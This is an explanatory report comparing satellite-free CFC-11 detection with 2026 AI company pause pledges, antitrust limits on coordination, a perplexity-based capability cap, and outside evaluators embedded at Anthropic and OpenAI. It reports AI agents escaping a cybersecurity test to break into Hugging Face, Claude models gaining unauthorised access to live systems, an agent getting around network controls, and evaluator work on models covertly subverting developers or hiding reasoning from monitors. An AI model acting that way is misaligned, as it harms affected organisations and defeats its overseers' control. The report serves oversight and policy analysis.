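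The gas could have declined more slowly for reasons other than rising emissions, such as a change in how air moves between the lower atmosphere and the stratosphere, where sunlight destroys the gas. Montzka and colleagues found that such changes might account for as much as half of the apparent increase in emissions, but not all of it. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown by 50 percent, which happened in their simulations only if emissions rose.

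Air samples from the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii suggested that the CFC-11 was coming from eastern Asia. Two other industrial gases that the region emits in large amounts had risen and fallen together at the observatory every autumn since 2009, and after 2012 CFC-11 began to rise and fall with them. Old foam was an unlikely source, because it would have had to release CFC-11 twice as fast as it had 15 years earlier. The team concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 and not reporting it.

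A year later, Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and his colleagues traced much of the increase to eastern China. Stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan recorded spikes of CFC-11 whenever polluted air passed over. The spikes grew after 2012, while stations in Europe, North America and Australia showed emissions falling. The researchers used weather data to simulate how plumes would have travelled, then looked for the pattern of emissions that best matched the readings. Eastern China's increase came mostly from Shandong, Hebei and the surrounding provinces, as Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* explains. It amounted to about 7,000 tonnes a year, or 40 to 60 percent of the global rise, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*.

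The measurements could not show which industry was responsible, but journalists and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had reported that Chinese foam makers were using the gas. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* notes that Chinese authorities found and closed some illegal plants. The other parties asked their scientific advisers to investigate and began work on expanding the monitoring network, but did not impose trade sanctions on China.

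Emissions then fell quickly. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) found that concentrations began falling much faster in late 2018 or early 2019. Emissions in 2019 were about 52,000 tonnes, close to their level before the violation. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Prinn and Rigby, 2021) found a matching fall in emissions there. The timing suggests that exposure and the Chinese closures worked, but doesn't show how much each contributed. Some of the illegal CFC-11 is probably still in building and appliance foam and will escape over the coming decades.

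The violation began after 2012 and became public in May 2018, so discovery took more than five years. The parties that complied could tolerate the delay because six years of extra emissions at 13,000 tonnes a year come to 78,000 tonnes, less than a quarter of what the world emitted in a single year at the peak in the late 1980s. The foam makers who obeyed the ban had more reason to complain, since they had to compete with firms using a cheaper, illegal ingredient.

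### Monitoring from the air

Scientists could detect the violation by measuring the air, without needing permission to enter a Chinese factory. CFC-11 stays in the air for about 50 years, and the wind carries it around the world, so a station on a Hawaiian mountain can register emissions from another continent. Because CFC-11 has no significant natural source and legal production had ended, old products were the only other large source that scientists had to rule out. The stations also revealed only a factory's emissions, which avoided the trade-off between transparency and security that had obstructed arms inspections.

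The researchers had an advantage over treaty inspectors because several independent groups could measure the same air. A government that disputed the Hawaiian readings would also have had to explain those from South Korea and Japan. This made a false alarm less likely and made it harder for the accused state to claim bias.

But air measurements show emissions, not production. A factory can seal CFC-11 into foam today, and most of the gas will escape years later. The stations also covered only part of the world, which is why nobody could locate the rest of the increase. Even where coverage was good, the models could only trace emissions to a group of provinces, so the Chinese authorities had to find the plants and close them.

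## AI companies' promises to pause, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, the leading AI companies began promising to hold back models that became too dangerous. The promises were voluntary, and they left each company room to reconsider if its competitors did not follow. Outsiders had to rely mostly on what the companies reported about themselves, because they had no equivalent of the air sampling that let scientists catch illegal CFC makers. A data centre emits nothing that shows how dangerous the AI model inside has become.

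### Three policies and their exits

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three policies worked in roughly the same way. The company would test its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If a model crossed a set threshold, the company would hold it back or stop developing it until certain safeguards were in place.

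Each policy came to include a clause about competitors:

- **Anthropic.** The first version allowed the company to loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless AI programme. A later version was broader. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards".
- **OpenAI.** Under the 2025 version, if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, and would announce the adjustment.
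- **Google DeepMind.** The 2025 version warned that the company's adoption of its own measures "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

These clauses protect a company from S, the payoff for restraint while a rival races. They resemble the contingent commitments that Ostrom described among users of shared resources. But a farmer who shares irrigation water can see whether his neighbour's gate is open, while an AI company has to infer a rival's safeguards largely from what the rival publishes. Each clause also lets the company judge for itself whether the rival has fallen short. Even then, the rival hasn't broken an agreement, because it set its own thresholds and never promised to meet anyone else's.

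### A plan to pause together

In September 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a way for developers to stop at the same time. It had five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check the most capable ("frontier") models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on that model and similar ones, and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models too.
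4. The developer contains the model, studies why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes only when the model meets a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme.

| Version | Who runs the tests | What enforces the pause | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outside testers | Public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
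| Pausing agreement | An auditor | Contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all developers | The auditor, under its contracts | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An auditor | A regulator, with fines | The regulator |

They wanted the law to require pauses eventually, but thought the mutual auditor struck the best balance between what would help society and what companies might accept. Every developer would sign a contract with the same auditor, let it test all their frontier models, and allow it to tell the others about a failure. This would reduce the risk of complying first, because every developer would receive the notice at the same time and none could resume without the auditor's permission. The auditor could also check, to some extent, whether the others had stopped, because it would have access to their models.

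Alaga and Schuett also listed many difficulties. A developer might trigger a pause dishonestly, to hold back its rivals if it was ahead or to catch up if it was behind. It could also pay the contractual penalty and carry on, as a medieval merchant could ignore a judgment that cost more than his future trade was worth. Developers might train their models to pass the tests, or have one version tested and release another. The version of GPT-4 that outside testers examined was not the one OpenAI released. Some safety research also makes models more capable, so a company could keep advancing during a pause.

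The proposal left open how dangerous a model must be to fail and how similar another model must be to fall under the same pause. If too many models count as similar, most of the companies that have to stop will have done nothing wrong, and a false alarm will set each of them back.

In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93 percent agreed that developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. AI companies adopted testing for such capabilities but kept the decision to pause for themselves. In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to share information about threats and worrying capabilities. No major developer has announced an agreement to pause if a rival's model fails a test.

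### Anthropic drops its pledge

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its promise to stop training whenever it could not be sure that a model past the threshold would be safe with safety roadmaps and published risk reports. According to Semafor, a board member explained that the company no longer wanted to bind itself in advance, and an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The AI Monitor's *The Voluntary Brake* objects that a safety promise is only a belief if no outsider can halt the work or penalize the company for continuing.

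Anthropic still promised to delay development if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A lead raises S, because a company that is six months ahead can stop for three months and still be ahead. The new promise therefore applies when a company gives up relatively little by stopping, but not when the race is close and the temptation to cut corners is strongest. If two companies had the same policy and neither was ahead, neither would have to stop, even if both would rather stop together than race.

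One argument for the change is that a promise a company would abandon under pressure is worse than none, because it misleads anyone who relies on it. The threat to resume racing in Gan's model can have the same weakness. But the old pledge gave rivals a definite standard to match. After February, they had only Anthropic's own estimate of its lead, which they could not check.

### Pauses after the companies' own incidents

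In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) had escaped a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The same month, according to Business Standard, Anthropic reported three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems.

Both companies then stopped some of their work. For two weeks, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. It also delayed parts of its next model, GPT-6 Astra, which showed signs of reaching the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's framework. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI paused training again after an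 agent got around its network controls. It also shelved Astra's successor, which had done worse in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

These pauses were costly, but a company did not need to trust its rivals to make them. The prisoner's dilemma in the first section had payoffs of R = 4, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 2. Suppose a company discovers that its own system may attack other people's computers, and that continuing would cost it 3 in lawsuits, repairs and lost customers. Its payoff for racing then falls from 5 to 2 if the rival restrains itself (T), and from 2 to −1 if the rival also races (P). Restraint still yields 4 and 0 in those cases, so it is the better choice either way. Once the company fixes the fault, the original payoffs return, and so does the incentive to race.

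The pauses show that large AI companies can interrupt important work at short notice and survive the loss. They are poor evidence of what a company would do if its own systems seemed safe and the danger came from the race as a whole, because the benefit of holding back would then depend on whether its competitors held back too.

### The call to pace the frontier

Employees titled their July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, and Amodei took up the phrase on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had seen little point in slowing down in 2023, because models were then too weak to reveal much about the dangers. He argued that AI was now speeding up its own development, and that an extra year or two before it reached "critical levels" could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

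Amodei's plan began with outside evaluators inside each company, which Anthropic promised to admit without waiting for anyone else. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on "common safety standards as well as limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", with their governments' help. International agreements, including with China, would come last. He thought regulation would be the most effective way to slow development, because it would also bind companies that refused to cooperate.

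His rivals supported different parts of this:

- Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should "pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too. He accepted that safety work would slow progress and said this would be "well worth this cost".
- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the "right path forward". He had proposed an industry-wide body in July that would test models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown.
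- Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right". He also repeated a suggestion that competitors review each other's models before release. Experts in the survey cited by Alaga and Schuett had been lukewarm about this idea, giving it an average of 0.7 on a scale from −2 to 2.

None of these replies committed a company to a particular pace. Altman and Amodei promised access for evaluators, which can help rivals check whether a company is keeping to a limit once one is set.

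Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies from one country would set the rules for everyone. He did not want the rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver", he said in a reply quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, called the plan a cartel. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) agrees with Sacks and argues that audits are a fixed cost that large companies can absorb but start-ups can't.

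Trump also rejected a slowdown. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, he said that "whoever wins AI, wins", called fear of AI a hoax and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The economist George Stigler had argued in the 1970s that industries usually seek regulation because they benefit from it.

The critics are right that a slowdown could enrich the leading companies. But companies won't join an agreement unless it leaves them better off, so the potential profit alone doesn't show that the danger is invented. The makers of CFCs also stood to profit from the Montreal Protocol, but governments negotiated its limits and scientists outside the industry measured the damage. A limit written by the AI companies would lack both protections, so Gomez's objection applies more to who writes the rules than to whether there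 should be any.

### What competitors may lawfully agree

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies that agree to delay their next models give customers less choice and face less pressure to improve. Courts could therefore treat such an agreement as a pact to restrict output or slow innovation, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight. European Union law contains a similar ban. Alaga and Schuett add that American courts may not excuse an anticompetitive agreement because it serves a good cause.

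Several ways to lower the antitrust risk have been suggested. Each company can decide to pause without discussing it with the others. It can warn competitors about a dangerous capability without mentioning its plans or urging them to stop. An independent auditor or a regulator can pass on the warning, so that competitors never speak directly. Companies should avoid explicit limits on price or output that would raise their profits, and should not retaliate against developers that stay outside the scheme.

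This advice rules out much of what made earlier agreements safe to join, such as the Montreal Protocol's restrictions on trade with outsiders. AI companies that collectively refused to deal with a developer that rejected the limits could be breaking the law. Separate promises are legally safer, but a company that makes one has no assurance that the others will do the same. And if it announces that it will slow down only when its rivals do, regulators may see an invitation to collude.

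Whether companies need a waiver therefore depends on what they want to do. Altman said OpenAI did not have to wait for an exemption or a new law before acting on safety, and he was right about measures a company can take alone, such as admitting evaluators or delaying its own model. An agreement among rivals to limit how fast they develop is legally much riskier. In September Amodei called for a narrow waiver and wanted the American government to mediate talks on such agreements, or at least make them possible. Existing law gives only partial cover. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, for example, can reduce the damages companies face over registered joint research, but a promise to do less research is hard to fit under it.

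Congress could create a safe harbour, legal protection for a party that follows a specified standard. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports resistance from lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies, who fear a waiver would strengthen the largest developers. A law that imposed the same limit on every developer would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of agreeing among themselves. It would also partly answer Gomez's objection, although large companies could still lobby over the details.

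### A limit based on prediction

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a more measurable promise, in which developers would agree on a capability level that none would exceed until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models. He suggested basing the limit partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every possibility. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

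log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

A lower score means better predictions. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one-half would score 0.69. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports OpenAI's published scores. The middle column shows the typical probability for the correct token that each score implies, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

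| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model that began solving open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Further "transformative capabilities", not yet known |

The measure is attractive because a developer can calculate it for any model, however it was built. But companies can't yet compare their scores. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its score per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so the sum of −ln p over the passage is 120 for both. If the first divides the passage into 150 tokens and the second into 180, they score 0.80 and 0.67 respectively. Only the second would have crossed a limit of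 0.70.

Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix that problem, but not the choice of test material. OpenAI's figures come from its own private code, so rivals can't reproduce them, and a public test would soon end up in training data. A trusted third party could keep a secret test and run it on every company's models, much as Alaga and Schuett's mutual auditor would have done.

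Another weakness, which Pachocki acknowledged, is that a model can become more capable by reasoning longer before it answers, without any improvement in perplexity. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its products grew more dangerous. This is one reason he wanted to combine perplexity with other measurements.

OpenAI accepted a small disadvantage before anyone else did by publishing its scores. Pachocki conceded that they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". But *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) notes that he named neither a first limit nor a date when it would take effect. Altman endorsed the proposal, but the coverage mentions no other developer that had agreed to it.

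### Anthropic's delay

Eight days later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for legislation and listed steps Anthropic had already taken. The company had postponed the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

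Of the pauses in 2026, this one comes closest to early compliance. Anthropic gave up time without any rival promising to do the same, and the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If its nearest competitor were three months behind, a six-week delay would use up half its lead. The pause is what Kydd calls a costly signal, but an ambiguous one, because Anthropic also used the time to protect its model from theft, which it had commercial reasons to do. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that Anthropic presented its steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. A rival that matched the delay therefore could not count on Anthropic to repeat it.

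Amodei's proposed law would require a company that developed a much more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one, except for safety work. If every company observed the same wait, none would fall behind the others by waiting. The law would also let regulators block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but Amodei gave no values for the thresholds.

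The waiting period has a definite length, but an outsider could hardly tell whether a company was keeping to it. Satellites can count missile silos, but a data centre training a model's successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. To check compliance, someone inside the company would have to see what the model was doing.

Amodei still considered a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. In the first section's terms, his answer would show whether Anthropic prefers mutual restraint to racing once it no longer fears being overtaken. One of Amodei's reasons for opposing a pause, that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, would disappear if those states stopped too. His other reasons,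 that AI will bring great benefits and that careful developers can build it safely, would remain. He may therefore want everyone to slow down but not to stop, and in that case a scheme that assured him others had stopped would not change his mind.

By early December 2026, no company had publicly accepted a numerical limit on its AI development that a competitor could check. Congress may take up the question next, since Democrats will control both houses from January and their leaders have called for AI legislation (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). The president, however, opposes broad restrictions.

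## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

A company's training schedules, unreleased models and internal messages would show whether it was keeping a promise to slow down, but its rivals can't see them. Embedded evaluators can see them, because they are outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access to its internal systems and staff. In September 2026 Amodei and Altman promised to admit such evaluators, and Altman said they would have "employee-like access". By the end of November Anthropic and OpenAI had both signed agreements, on very different terms.

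The terms of outside evaluators' access determine what they can see and what they can tell others. The redaction right, a company's power to remove information from an evaluator's published report, is especially important.

### A trial run at OpenAI

OpenAI tried the idea before either promise. From 21 July to 11 August, the safety nonprofits Redwood Research and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) each sent one researcher to OpenAI's offices. METR, which is based in Berkeley, tests advanced AI models. The broadcaster CNA reports that the researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They had escorts on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building.

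METR and Redwood found weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had no right to disclose on their own that it had done so. Readers couldn't tell whether a gap in the summary meant that the evaluators had found nothing or that OpenAI had removed something. This arrangement can help a company fix its safeguards, but it gives competitors little reason for confidence.

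### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

METR's next study, at Anthropic, examined how much AI was speeding up the development of new AI. If the effect is large, dangerous abilities could arrive sooner than governments and safety researchers expect. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined test scores for unreleased models, computing power, past gains in efficiency, staff numbers and internal surveys. METR published the findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

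The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the best scores rose before and after October 2025. It estimated that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which means Anthropic had made about two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year.

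The result depends on the choice of models and methods. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to such tests than its competitors' models.

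METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on vaguer ones, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. But AI might take over more of the research and speed it up further. METR saw no obstacle likely to stop progress within 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study.

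It was harder to work out how much of the acceleration came from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and that other factors contributed substantially in late 2025. Employees who answered informal polls said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave these answers very little weight. One reason is that a faster worker doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. If coding takes up half of a project's time and AI makes it 12 times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times faster, because the other work takes as long as before.

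METR also read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. The public statement was not plainly false, but only someone with access to the private version could have seen how much it left out.

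### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information under the study's terms, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that material had been redacted, and say whether its findings depended on it. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

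Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, gave two reasons for the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

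METR said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them. Outsiders couldn't weigh that evidence or compare it with evidence from elsewhere, so they had to rely on METR's judgement more than METR considered ideal. METR also told readers that its own "pipeline of information was relatively narrow" and that Anthropic had refused a small number of its requests for data, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports.

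McCandlish's second reason is serious, because the evidence that best explains why a company is speeding up may also help others do the same. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off between transparency and security in arms control. But the commercial reason would justify many of the same deletions, and a reader can't tell which reason explains each deletion. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress should ask to see the full report and subpoena Anthropic. Lawmakers could then judge the evidence without giving it to competitors, provided they kept it secret.

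### METR's embedded team at Anthropic

The November assessment was separate from the evaluator programme that Amodei had promised. Anthropic and METR had begun it earlier, and its redaction terms were much broader than those Anthropic announced for its embedded evaluators on 15 October.

Anthropic is creating three tiers of access for outside evaluators, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report on these terms. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public. Those in the top tier have similar publication rights and nearly the same access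 as an employee. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier so far.

Anthropic has given six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. It is encouraging staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR can then say what kind of information was removed and whether it thinks the redaction was justified.

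That right to comment gives Anthropic a reason not to misuse its right to redact. If the company deletes an embarrassing finding and calls it a trade secret, METR can tell readers that it disagrees. METR cannot restore the passage, so like the merchant judge in Milgrom and colleagues' model, it can only damage a reputation. How well this deters Anthropic depends on METR's willingness to criticise the company that gives it access.

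If these terms had applied to the November assessment, METR might have published much more of its evidence. Figures on computing power and research efficiency are not customer data or legal advice, and many of them do not describe a model's design. However, Anthropic's announcement gives examples of the categories rather than a full list, and the company could interpret "model architecture" broadly.

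METR's team inside the company also cannot examine model architecture, which may be the most important gap. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators check this reasoning for bad intentions. During the summer, workers at several AI companies discussed designs that could reason for longer while writing less down. METR might notice a change in what a model writes, but it could examine the design that caused the change only if Anthropic allowed it.

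The terms followed hard bargaining. Reuters reported that week that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic then became more flexible. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had publicly asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, publish promptly and be open about restrictions.

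### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's relations with outside evaluators meanwhile became part of a dispute over leaks. Around the start of October, the company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It had accused them of mishandling confidential information, including passing material to an outside safety organisation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, for which METR's team spent six days at the company. He wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that he was fired for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

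*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, gives a fuller account. OpenAI began an investigation after a news site described a secret technique in its Astra model. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, who had helped METR with its inquiry. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies being the leaker.

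All three researchers deny sharing confidential information outside OpenAI. They had been raising concerns about model designs that would be harder to monitor, and Korbak and Balesni believe OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety first. Balesni said he had permission to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from it. Wang said OpenAI gave her a different reason, that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She said she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove that access, and that she had opened one sensitive message by mistake.

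OpenAI's research leaders replied that the three had broken clear policies, and that the investigation found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what their open letter described. The reply, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, also denies that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of the messaging app Signal, but that this was not the only reason. She added that the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself.

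Nobody outside the company can tell who is right without the investigation's evidence. Leaking a company's designs would be a good reason to dismiss someone, but a company that wanted less scrutiny could also use the accusation as a pretext. Either way, the effect on evaluators may be similar. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties. He has an interest in the dispute, but the fear is easy to believe, since employees who can't tell which conversations are allowed will avoid them all. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for contact between their staff and auditors.

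### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors for a first phase of evaluations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcements. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models do what their developers intend. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs.

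The assessors can see some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and partly trained models, as far as each evaluation requires. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying. Apollo's access covers four claims:

- that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' controls
- that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour
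- that models have not attempted it during use inside OpenAI
- that their reasoning would give them away if they did.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo to protect security or intellectual property, or because sharing it isn't technically feasible, but not because it would look bad. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. The rules are clear, as Korbak wanted, but they make it hard for a worried employee to speak to Apollo in private.

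Apollo will publish two reports, which will list the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

Apollo can publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. If Apollo finds the gap in the system's records, it can report the finding. Otherwise, it must ask OpenAI to confirm the statement. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions, but it can't publish what the engineer said.

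The rule guards against false alarms, because employees can be mistaken or hold grudges, but it also lets OpenAI keep true statements out of the report. The more often OpenAI refuses to confirm harmless statements, the less readers can infer from a refusal. Suppose that 20 percent of the statements Apollo submits are damaging, and that OpenAI declines to confirm 90 percent of those. If it also declines 30 percent of the harmless ones to protect confidentiality, the chance that a refused statement is damaging is about 43 percent. If it declines only 5 percent of the harmless ones, the chance is about 82 percent.

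These are the terms of the four best-documented arrangements:

| | OpenAI pilot | METR's study of Anthropic's research | METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates (2026) | 21 July to 11 August | 12 August to 29 October | Announced 15 October | Four months, agreed in November |
| Staff | 2 | About 2.5 full-time | 6 | 6 |
| Access | Code, documentation, some technical staff | Internal data, about 15 interviews | Close to that of Anthropic's risk teams | Material relevant to agreed claims, approved staff |
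| Subject | OpenAI's monitoring of its agents | How far AI speeds up research | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims about subversion |
| What the company may redact | Sensitive information | Any non-public information | Narrow categories | Confidential information, including evidence |
| What the evaluator may disclose about redactions | Nothing on its own | That they occurred, and whether findings depend on them | What kind of information is missing, and whether it agrees | How they affect its conclusions |

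Critics argue that OpenAI's terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees at all (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). "Imagine being an 'employee'" on such terms, she said. She added that interviews matter because employees can tell evaluators what they are missing.

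OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It presented the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary pledge that AI companies had signed in September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The Accord is a weaker standard than Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, the choice of partners and the fact that OpenAI started it voluntarily, but he concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. That seems right, because although a pilot can reasonably begin with narrow questions, people who need permission to talk to most of the staff do not have employee-like access.

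### Small teams that depend on an invitation

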